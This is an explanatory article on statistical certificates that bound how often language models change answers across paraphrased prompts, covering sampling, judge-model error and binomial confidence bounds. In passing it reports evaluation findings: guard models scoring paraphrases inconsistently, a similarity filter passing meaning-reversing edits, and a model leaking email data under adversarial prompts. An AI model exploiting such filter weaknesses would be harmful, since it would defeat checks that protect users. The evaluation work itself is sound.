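# Statistical certificates for the consistency of language model answers across prompt variants

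## What a consistency certificate says

A consistency certificate is an upper bound on how often a language model changes its answer when someone rewords a question or adds irrelevant text to it. Testers obtain the bound by random sampling and state a confidence level for it, usually 95%. Most of this work uses a confidence interval that dates from 1934, but applying these statistics to language models is recent.

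### A reply is a random draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A program picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over replies to any given prompt. This distribution is too large to list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of only 20 tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*), but each call to the model draws one reply from it.

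Temperature is the setting that controls how spread out the draws are. The model first computes a raw score z for each token. The program then divides every score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities, using a formula that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives as:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

A certificate holds only for the settings at which the tester ran the model. Temperature is one such setting, and lowering it makes unusual replies rarer. If only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1, the likelier one would have a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one prompt from one model and saw four harmful ones at temperature 1.0 and none at 0.7.

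Even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, a user can get different answers to identically worded prompts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, changes how the arithmetic rounds.

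### One question, four prompts

Take a simple question as the anchor prompt, meaning the original from which the tester makes all the others:

- Anchor prompt: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?"
- Paraphrase: "How long does a train take if it departs at 14:10 and gets in at 16:45?"
- Paraphrase: "Departure is at 14:10 and arrival at 16:45. What is the travel time of this train?"
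- Context insertion: "The station café closes at 18:00. A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?"

The last three prompts are variants, which are versions of the anchor prompt changed in ways that should not affect the answer (2 hours 35 minutes). The generator is the program or language model that writes the variants, and the target model is the model that answers them.

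Suppose the target model replies "2 hours 35 minutes" to three of the prompts and "2 hours 25 minutes" to the one about the café. These replies are inconsistent. If it had replied "2 hours 25 minutes" to all four, it would have been consistent but wrong every time. Consistency is a property of several replies taken together, so an inconsistency, unlike an error, can't be found by checking one reply.

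Computer security has a well-developed theory of such properties. A standard example is non-interference, which in a simple form requires that any two runs of a program with the same public inputs produce the same observable output, whatever the secret inputs were. Revealing a leak takes at least two runs, whereas one run is enough to refute an ordinary safety property, as *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) explains. Researchers therefore call non-interference a 2-safety property. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines the general case, a k-safety property, as one where the bad event never involves more than k runs. Agreement between the answers to an anchor prompt and to one variant has the same form, with k equal to 2.

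The analogy with non-interference breaks down at one point, because non-interference forbids even one bad pair. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes a harmless program that breaks this rule only because its output is not deterministic. A language model at a temperature above 0 is in much the same position, because some bad pair almost always has a probability above zero. Testers therefore ask how often bad pairs occur, and they treat each comparison between replies as one observation.

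### How often models change their answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to check that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They started from 2,781 questions in two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500), and used GPT-4.1-mini to reword each question several times. They discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, and any that either a judge model or a separate entailment model did not accept as equivalent. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this pipeline in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Thirteen models then answered every version under deterministic decoding.

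Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the label of the original answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority label across the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting labels. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had the same accuracy by majority vote as on the original wordings, even though 23% of the questions changed label, because the gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the thirteen models on the factual questions, but its answers still had conflicting labels in 30% of the SimpleQA sets and 15% of the GSM8K sets.

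The 47% is a share of sets, not of paraphrases, and sets with more paraphrases are more likely to contain a conflict. If a model changed its answer on 5% of paraphrases, independently each time, about a third of sets with eight paraphrases would contain a conflict. Some disagreement also goes uncounted, because two different wrong answers are both labeled "incorrect".

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tried a wider range of changes on 19 multi-step problems in science, economics and mathematics. Besides paraphrasing, they reordered the facts, lengthened or shortened the text, and set the problem in an academic or a business context. These are six of the eight changes they describe as meaning-preserving. Of the other two, one returns the prompt untouched and one adds contrasting scenarios, which they themselves treat as a control that alters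 the meaning.

Seven models each gave one reply to each problem under each change, at temperature 0.7. De Zarzà and colleagues scored each reply by its similarity to a reference solution, using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and counted it as stable if the score moved by less than 0.05. The share of stable replies ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

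These percentages are weak evidence about the size of the problem. All seven match whole counts out of 152 (19 problems times eight changes), so they appear to include both the untouched prompt and the control. With a single reply at temperature 0.7, some of the variation must be chance. Two solutions can also be equally similar to a reference while ending in different numbers.

De Zarzà and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more fragile, but by their own figures the larger model was more stable in two of the three model families that they tested at two sizes. Faghih and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen 3 were more consistent.

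Newer models may be steadier, at least on some tasks. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on decisions in clinical cases. Across five intensities of paraphrase, the models departed from their usual decision in under 9% of trials on average, compared with 3% when the prompt was repeated unchanged. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). But this doesn't set an upper limit on how large the difference could be, which someone deploying the model would want to know.

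### A complete certificate

A certificate supplies that upper limit. Here is one for the train question, with nothing left out:

> We drew 50 variants of the anchor prompt independently from generator G. For each variant, we put both it and the anchor prompt to the target model and checked whether the two answers gave the same duration. All 50 pairs agreed. With 95% one-sided confidence, the inconsistency rate is at most 5.8%.

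The inconsistency rate is the probability that a comparison of this kind, made with a newly drawn variant, is inconsistent. The 5.8% figure is the inconsistency rate at which 50 comparisons in a row would all be consistent only 5% of the time. "One-sided" means that the tester has set only an upper limit on the rate.

The statement consists of a variant distribution, a comparison rule, a sample and a confidence level. If any of these is missing, 5.8% has no definite meaning.

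The variant distribution determines which rewordings count and how much weight each one gets. Here generator G defines it, including its instructions and any filter that discards bad paraphrases. The bound applies only to this distribution. If G writes only tidy, formal English, the certificate doesn't cover users who type in fragments. The certificate can also hold even if particular wordings flip the answer every time, as long as G rarely produces them. Ruling those out would take a worst-case proof, which covers every input in a defined set.

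Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language in which a tester has to write the prompt distribution out as a program. One of their results is that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, with 95% confidence, under adversarial prompt distributions. Those last four words are part of the result, and a gentler distribution could give a very different number. (The example also shows that the same method can certify bad behaviour, by bounding a failure rate from below.)

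The tester must also decide what counts as agreement. Under an exact-match rule, "2 hours 35 minutes" and "155 minutes" would count as inconsistent. A judge model would probably treat them as the same, but judge models make mistakes. The certificate bounds how often answers are inconsistent under the chosen rule, so its usefulness depends on how good that rule is.

The sample consists of the 50 comparisons and their outcomes. The calculation assumes that the variants are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that none influences another. A tester breaks this assumption by rewriting the generator's instructions halfway through, or by steering later variants towards wordings that caused trouble earlier. If the generator happens to write the same paraphrase twice, both copies belong in the sample, because removing duplicates would change the distribution.

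### What the 95% refers to

The certificate's 95% confidence level is how often intervals computed in this way would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them were correct. It is not the probability that the inconsistency rate is below 5.8%, because that rate is a fixed, unknown number that either is or isn't below 5.8%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives this definition and lists the probability reading among the common misinterpretations of confidence intervals.

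The confidence level describes the procedure that produces the bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random and produces intervals that cover the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples, from a confidence interval, which is one fixed output of that procedure. If a thousand testers each drew their own 50 variants of the train question and computed a bound from them, on average at least 950 would publish a true statement. Nothing in a tester's report would show whether its statement was one of the false ones.

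If the true inconsistency rate is 6%, slightly above the 5.8% bound, a tester has a 4.5% chance of drawing 50 consistent pairs anyway and issuing a false certificate. If the true rate is 10%, that chance falls to 0.5%. If the true rate is 1%, about 61% of testers will see no inconsistency and report "at most 5.8%", which is true but loose.

Saying that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right requires a prior distribution, a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Making the claim without a prior is a persistent mistake. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* cites a 1999 study that gave a version of this misreading as the correct interpretation.

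The guarantee applies to the procedure, so it also depends on which results the tester reports. Someone who tests 20 anchor prompts, each with a true rate of 6%, has about a 60% chance of getting at least one clean sample. If they publish only that one, its stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

### Certificates and benchmark scores

A benchmark score summarises performance on a fixed list of items. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark built to measure consistency under paraphrase, so it makes a fair comparison with a certificate. Each multiple-choice question comes in its original wording and in one paraphrase each by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi measured how much a model's accuracy varied across the three wordings, averaged this over all questions, and reported the result on a logarithmic scale where higher means steadier. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude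 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19.

The scores are useful for ranking the models, but a user can't infer from them how likely either model is to change its answer on a fourth wording, because the three wordings are not a sample from any stated distribution. The questions are also a biased sample, because Choi kept only the roughly 10,300 out of 31,600 on which Llama-3.1-8B was reliable for some wordings and not for others. This selection deliberately makes the benchmark harder, but it also means that Llama-3.1-8B is compared on questions chosen because its answers to them were inconsistent.

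Faghih and colleagues report percentages with a similar limit. They call these figures "conservative lower bounds" on instability, because real users vary their wording more than filtered paraphrases do. That argument is plausible, but the figures aren't statistical bounds, since they have no confidence level.

Few testers add a margin of error to a benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

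## Defining an inconsistency and its rate

The certificate for the train question compared each variant's answer with the anchor prompt's answer. A tester could instead compare the answers to two variants, or look for any disagreement within a larger group of variants. The same model can have very different inconsistency rates under these definitions, so a tester has to say which rate the certificate bounds.

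### Three rates

Let q be the anchor prompt and f(x) the target model's answer to a prompt x. Let V, V1, V2 and so on be independent draws from the variant distribution, and let ≠ mean that the comparison rule finds two answers inconsistent. The three rates are:

- Anchor rate: Pr[f(V) ≠ f(q)]
- Pairwise rate: Pr[f(V1) ≠ f(V2)]
- All-of-k rate: Pr[f(V1), ..., f(Vk) do not all agree]

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same wording (in practice, its answers can vary). It answers A on 90% of the variants and B on the other 10%.

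The anchor rate then depends on the model's answer to the anchor prompt. The rate is 10% if that answer is A and 90% if it is B, even though the model's answers to the variants are the same in both cases.

The pairwise rate is the probability that two random variants get different answers, regardless of the answer to the anchor prompt. If 90% of variants get A and 10% get B, two random variants both get A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both get B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they disagree with probability 18%. With any number of possible answers, the rate is 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the share of variants that get answer a.

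If a model answers A on 90% of prompt variants and B on the rest, five random variants all get A with probability 0.9^5 = 59% and almost never all get B, so they contain a disagreement 41% of the time. For k variants, the rate is 1 − Σ P(a)^k, where P(a) is the probability of answer a. This rate grows with k and reaches 65% for ten variants.

The anchor rate suits a company that has carefully checked one wording and wants to know what happens when customers use others. The pairwise rate is more natural when two people might ask the same question and neither wording is special. The all-of-k rate fits a team of k people who will all rely on the answer.

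A bound on the anchor rate also bounds the other two rates. If k variants all agree with the anchor prompt's answer, they agree with each other, so the all-of-k rate is at most 1 − (1 − anchor rate)^k. The train certificate's 5.8% bound therefore implies a pairwise rate of at most 11.3% and an all-of-five rate of at most about 26%. The reverse does not hold, since the example has a pairwise rate of 18% and an anchor rate of 90%.

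The anchor rate also needs the fewest variants to test. Fifty variants provide 50 comparisons with the anchor prompt, but only 25 separate pairs or 10 separate groups of five. The same 50 variants can form 1,225 different pairs, but these pairs share members and so aren't independent draws.

Published consistency figures are hard to compare because they use different definitions. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's label on the original wording differed from its majority label for 3% of questions, while 15% of sets contained some conflict. They also estimated a pairwise rate by putting the observed shares into 1 − Σ P(a)². This calculation includes pairs of a wording with itself, which can't disagree, so with nine randomly drawn wordings it underestimates the rate by about a ninth on average.

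### One question or a population of questions

All three rates so far concern a single question. For the anchor rate, the probability in a one-question certificate is:

r(q) = Pr over V from D_q of [f(V) ≠ f(q)]

Here D_q is the variant distribution for question q. The question is fixed and only the variant is random. A population certificate also draws the question at random, from some distribution M of questions:

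R = Pr over Q from M, then V from D_Q, of [f(V) ≠ f(Q)]

The population rate R is the average of r(Q) over the population of questions, so it can be low even when r(Q) is high for some questions. For example, a model that never changes its answer on 99 questions and always changes it on the hundredth has a population rate of 1%. R does limit how common such questions can be. If R is at most 2%, no more than 4% of questions can have a rate of 50% or higher.

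Inconsistency rates can differ greatly between easy and hard cases. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models, which classify replies as safe or unsafe, on paraphrases of model replies. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard v3 changed its verdict on at least one paraphrase for 83% of the replies it had originally scored as ambiguous, but for only 0.25% of those it had scored as confidently safe. This model's inconsistency rate over a population would therefore mostly reflect the share of ambiguous replies in that population.

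Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, certify one question at a time. They study verifiers, which are models that assess answers, before and after training on transcripts of debates between other models. The worry is that training on one task quietly damages the verifier's judgment on a related one. For each question about the related task, they draw fresh paraphrases from a fixed generator and check whether, on each one, training lowered the verifier's probability of choosing the right answer by more than a set amount, relative to its gain on the task it trained for. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that a new paraphrase of that question from the same generator would show no such damage.

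Their two benchmarks contain 222 and 101 questions. If a tester issued a separate 95% certificate for each of these 323 questions, as many as 16 could be false on average.

For a population certificate, the safest design is to draw a new question for every comparison. Testing 20 variants of each of 50 questions gives 1,000 comparisons, but those that share a question aren't independent. If flips depend mainly on the question, the sample contains little more information than 50 comparisons would.

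### Comparison rules

The comparison rule can miss a real inconsistency or flag answers as inconsistent when they mean the same thing. Misses are more serious for a certificate because they make the bound too low, while false alarms only make it higher than necessary.

Exact match compares two replies character by character, so it almost never misses a real inconsistency. Its false alarms matter little when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, but with free text it would count nearly every pair of replies as inconsistent, and the bound would be useless.

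A program can instead extract the final answer from each reply and compare only those answers. Faghih and colleagues do this for mathematics and convert equivalent forms, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same. This method misses any difference outside the final answer, such as when two replies give the same journey time but only one warns that the train doesn't run on Sundays.

Extraction also fails on some replies, and the tester must decide in advance what to do with them. Counting them as inconsistent keeps the upper bound valid, whereas dropping them can hide the behaviour under test. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sample 16 replies to each question, have a judge model group them by meaning, and exclude refusals. That may suit their purpose of measuring a model's confidence in its answers. In a consistency test, a model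 that answers A to 90% of variants and refuses the other 10% would have an anchor rate of 10% if refusals count as inconsistent and 0% if they are dropped.

Grading answers only as right or wrong hides disagreements between wrong answers. To count these, Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of the mathematics questions with each wrong number as its own category. Stronger models that looked stable when graded as right or wrong still varied in the numbers they gave.

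Under embedding similarity, two replies are consistent if their sentence embeddings are close enough. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Testers also use this method to score whether answers are correct, but according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), such scores mainly reflect the topic and miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two nearly identical sentences about grants with a similarity of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

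In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed filter meant to block rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It let through all 56 meaning-changing edits he tried, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". That edit had a similarity score of 0.96, and the filter blocks only scores below 0.60. He explains that a reversal often changes only a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words, so the score largely measures how much the wording changed.

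Frias also tested an answer-grading component from LlamaIndex, a popular software framework, at its default threshold. It accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. He built his test sets around this weakness, with only ten pairs in each category. The two best embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when he matched the amount of shared wording. A certificate based on an embedding threshold still needs a measurement of how often the threshold misses reversals.

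A judge model is another language model that the tester asks whether two answers mean the same thing. The prompt can be as simple as the one in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which gives the judge the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and requires a Yes or No reply. The same prompt works for comparing the answers to an anchor prompt and a variant.

Judges can handle paraphrase and negation, but like the models they assess, they can be sensitive to wording. One guard model that Pinneri and Louizos tested gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. A judge of equivalence does a different job from a guard model, but there is little reason to assume that wording doesn't affect it.

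Verdicts from judges and embedding thresholds can also be intransitive. A judge might accept "about two and a half hours" as equivalent to both "2 hours 25 minutes" and "2 hours 35 minutes", but not accept those two as equivalent to each other. The formulas with Σ P(a) and the step from the anchor rate to the other two rates assume that every answer belongs to exactly one class. A tester using a judge should therefore estimate the all-of-k rate directly, by checking every pair in each group.

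### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let p be the true inconsistency rate, meaning the rate a careful person would find, and r the rate that the judge reports. If the judge misses a share b of true inconsistencies and raises a false alarm on a share a of consistent pairs, then:

r = (1 − b) p + a (1 − p)

The false-alarm term can't be negative, so r is at least (1 − b) p. If sampling shows that r is at most U, it follows that:

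p ≤ U / (1 − b)

Suppose a judge finds no inconsistency in 50 comparisons. With 97.5% confidence, the rate r at which it flags inconsistencies is at most 7.1%. If the judge misses 20% of true inconsistencies, the bound on the true rate p is 7.1% / 0.8 = 8.9%.

The calculation starts from 7.1% rather than the earlier 5.8% because the tester has to estimate b, and that estimate can also be wrong. The tester therefore splits the allowed 5% error, with 2.5% for the bound on r and 2.5% for an upper bound on b. If the judge misses 12 of 100 truly inconsistent pairs of answers, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound on b of 20% at 97.5% confidence. The chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 5%, so the 8.9% holds with 95% confidence. Using the raw 12% would give 8.1%, but the 95% confidence level would no longer be valid.

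Finding the 100 inconsistent pairs may be the hardest part. If the target model is inconsistent 2% of the time, people would have to read about 5,000 pairs to find them. A tester will probably collect them from a less consistent model instead, and then has to assume that the judge misses inconsistencies at the same rate for both models.

A one-question certificate has a further problem. If the model gives only two answers to a question, the judge compares the same two each time and may always miss the difference. Its miss rate on that question could then be close to 100%, even though its average over many questions is 12%. The correction works for a population of questions that resembles the human-labelled pairs. For one question, people should label pairs of answers to that question or read the distinct answers, which is often feasible because there are few of them.

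Ignoring false alarms keeps the bound valid but can make it very loose. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct accuracy scores for the same problem with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a judge had the same error rates for consistency and the model's true inconsistency rate were 2%, the measured rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.2%, and 9.8 of those 11.2 points would be false alarms.

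Solving the equation for p removes the false alarms:

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

But a tester also has to estimate a, and small errors in a matter a great deal when p is small. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for this. People label a small set of replies to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge labels a much larger set. The tester picks a maximum acceptable failure rate α and calculates the rate the judge would report at that level, a + (1 − b − a) α. The test then lowers this threshold by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the large sample. The model passes if the judge's reported rate is below the lowered threshold.

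The margin can be large. Suppose the acceptable rate is 5%, and the judge misses 20% of inconsistencies and wrongly flags 10% of consistent pairs. The converted threshold is 13.5%. If the tester has 10,000 judge-labelled comparisons and human labels for 100 consistent and 100 inconsistent pairs, the margin lowers the threshold to 8.8%. A perfectly consistent model would then fail, because the judge would flag about 10% of its pairs. Labelling 1,000 consistent pairs instead of 100 raises the threshold to 11.9%, and the model would pass.

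Feng and colleagues prove that their test beats one that uses only the human labels under a condition that requires a good judge. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept false certifications at around the intended 5%. They claim error control for finite samples in their abstract, but their theorem includes an extra error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare or human labels very scarce, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases. Failures are usually rare in consistency certification, so the cruder method of dividing by 1 − b, with exact bounds, has the firmer guarantee.

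Prediction-powered inference is often a more efficient alternative. It adjusts the judge's average verdict on the large sample by the average gap between the judge's and people's verdicts on the labelled sample. Feng and colleagues found that it usually detected acceptable models more often than their own test did. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adapts it to nine common hypothesis tests. The paper notes that researchers usually report only how well the judge agreed with people on a small sample, then analyse the judge's scores as if they were correct.

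*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several of these methods and found that the best gave intervals about three times narrower than the Rogan-Gladen correction, with roughly the right coverage. But those intervals were still 27 to 30 percentage points wide, far too wide to certify a rate of a few percent. Judge quality also varied substantially between datasets, so a tester can't safely use error rates measured on a different task.

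### Consistent but wrong

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an inconsistency rate of zero, and so does a model that refuses every question, if the comparison rule treats refusals as equivalent.

Of the 13 models Faghih and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest conflicting labels on the SimpleQA questions, with conflicts in 4% of sets. But it answered only 1% of those questions correctly, and on a subset of them it declined to answer 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 38% correctly, although its labels conflicted much more often.

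Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats. They asked each question once with deterministic decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that a consistency test can't detect. The experiment used only one wording of each question, so some of the self-consistent errors might have changed under paraphrase.

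Some evidence also suggests that more consistent models are more prone to certain mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept. Higher self-consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to known medical mistakes, even after adjusting for the models' scores on medical benchmarks (p = 0.036). The association came mainly from differences between models. Within one model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on it.

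Training a model to be consistent can also make it less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same safety score. When they used the average score as the target, verdicts rarely flipped, but the models became biased towards safe verdicts and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell.

A tester can guard against all of this by checking the answer to the anchor prompt. If a question has one right answer and the model answers the anchor prompt correctly, every variant answer that agrees with it is also correct. An anchor rate of at most 5.8% then means the model answers at least 94.2% of variants correctly. If the model answers the anchor prompt incorrectly, the same certificate means it answers at most 5.8% of variants correctly.

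## Bounds from a fixed number of samples

The 5.8% in the train certificate follows from two numbers, the 50 comparisons and the zero inconsistencies among them. More generally, a tester makes n comparisons and counts k inconsistencies. If the draws are independent and each has the same probability p of being inconsistent, the count follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[k inconsistencies] = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

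Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n comparisons are inconsistent. The tester knows n and k and wants an upper bound on p. All methods in this section assume that the tester fixes n before starting, because stopping as soon as the results look good requires different methods.

### Hoeffding's bound

In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose S is the sum of n such quantities, and quantity i always lies between a_i and b_i. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the result, for any t above 0, as:

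Pr[S − E[S] ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ (b_i − a_i)²)

E[S] is the expected value of S. To apply the inequality, score each comparison 1 if the answers are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Every range b_i − a_i is then 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. S is the number of consistent comparisons, n − k, and its expected value is n(1 − p). The difference S − E[S] is therefore np − k, which is how many fewer inconsistencies the tester saw than the true rate would lead them to expect. Writing t as nε gives:

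Pr[p ≥ k/n + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed share by ε or more. The tester sets the right side equal to α, the error they are willing to accept, and solves for ε:

ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

With n = 50 and α = 5%, ln(1/α) is 3.00 and ε is √0.030, or 17.3%. A tester who saw no inconsistencies in the 50 samples can say with 95% one-sided confidence that the inconsistency rate is at most 17.3%.

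This derivation requires only that the draws be independent and that each score lie in a known range. The scores needn't be yes/no, so a judge model could grade the disagreement between two answers anywhere from 0 to 1. The rate may also differ from draw to draw, so a tester who takes ten variants from each of five generators gets a valid bound on the average rate across the five.

This generality makes the margin wide. The 17.3% depends only on n and α, so it is the same whether the tester sees no inconsistencies or 25. It has to be wide enough for a true rate near 50%, where the count varies most from sample to sample, so it is wider than necessary when the rate is near zero and the count hardly varies. If the true rate were 17.3%, the chance of 50 consistent comparisons in a row would be about 1 in 13,000, far below the 1 in 20 that a 95% confidence level allows.

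Mathematicians have since tightened Hoeffding's inequality, but the first improvement came only in 1995, according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004). For yes/no outcomes, a tester doesn't need a tighter inequality because the binomial formula gives the probabilities exactly.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked from the binomial probabilities themselves, and printed charts from which a reader could look up the limits. The one-sided upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer inconsistencies would turn up with probability exactly α:

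Σ (i from 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = α

At any rate above U, a result this good would be even rarer than α. When k is 0, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation has a simple solution:

(1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For n = 50 and α = 5%, the bound is 1 − 0.942 = 5.8%, about a third of the 17.3% that Hoeffding's inequality gives from the same data.

The limit U has its stated confidence level whatever the true rate p is. The certificate is false only if the tester sees so few inconsistencies that U falls below p. Let c be the largest count for which this happens, so the certificate is false exactly when the count is c or lower. Since U is below p at c, the probability of seeing c or fewer inconsistencies at rate p is less than α. The procedure therefore fails less than 5% of the time.

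This argument requires independent draws, yes/no outcomes, and the same p for every draw. Sampling from one fixed variant distribution gives every draw the same p. If the rates differ, the bound still holds for their average when k = 0, because the probability of that result is the product of the terms (1 − p_i), which is at most (1 − average rate)^n.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its true coverage can still be well above 95%, because counts are whole numbers and the upper limit therefore moves in jumps. With 50 comparisons the limit is never below 5.8%, so if the true rate is 5%, every tester's certificate is correct. In a comparison of interval methods, Brown, Cai and DasGupta call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the stated level.

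A certificate needs an interval whose coverage never falls below the stated level, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for the same reason. Approximate intervals are also least reliable when inconsistencies are rare. The usual textbook formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has a margin of zero when no inconsistencies are observed, so after 50 clean comparisons a certificate based on it would state that the model never changes its answer. The Wilson interval, which Brown and his co-authors recommend for general use, is much more reliable. But even the 95% Wilson interval covers the true rate only 84% of the time in large samples when that rate is about 0.18/n, where n is the number of comparisons, because a single chance inconsistency can push the interval's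 lower end above the true rate.

When a sample contains no inconsistencies, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit is the lowest upper bound a method can report while being wrong at most 5% of the time at every true inconsistency rate. After 50 comparisons, that limit is 5.8%. If a method reported 5% instead and the true rate were 5.5%, all 50 comparisons would be consistent 5.9% of the time, and each time the method would issue a false certificate.

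### One-sided and two-sided limits

For the same 50 clean comparisons, many papers would report an upper limit of 7.1%. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, use a two-sided interval that assigns α/2 = 2.5% to each tail. With no events observed, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%.

The two-sided upper limit of 7.1% is higher than the one-sided 5.8% because the two-sided interval reserves half of the allowed error for the lower limit. When k is 0, the lower limit is 0, which can't be too high, so that half goes unused and the 7.1% limit actually holds with 97.5% confidence. A tester who only wants to know that inconsistency is rare should use the one-sided limit, but has to choose the side before seeing the data. A tester who reports a one-sided upper limit when the results look good and a one-sided lower limit when they look bad could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

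A positive lower limit shows that a problem exists, but sampling gives one only after the problem has appeared in a sample. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this limitation for harmful replies to a single prompt. They search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Even a poor search can't give a total above the true probability of harm, so the total is a lower limit that needs no confidence level. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and gives no upper limit.

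The two-sided convention also affects published certificates. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) certifies how often a model's replies are free of bias when prompts differ only in a person's gender or race. The paper attaches randomly drawn prefixes to each set of prompts, some meant to provoke the model, and computes a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 50 draws. If all 50 are unbiased, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. Many of the reported average intervals, including three of the four for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run from 93% to 100%. That is the best result 50 draws can produce, so it can't distinguish a model that shows bias once in a thousand prompts from one that never does.

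### A sample with inconsistencies in it

Suppose the target model gives a different journey time on 2 of the 50 variants, an observed share of 4%. The equation for U now has three terms and must be solved numerically. At a rate of 12.06%, 50 comparisons would contain no inconsistencies with probability 0.16%, one with probability 1.11% and two with probability 3.73%. These add up to 5.0%, so the one-sided limit U is 12.1%. Hoeffding's bound is 4% + 17.3% = 21.3%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%.

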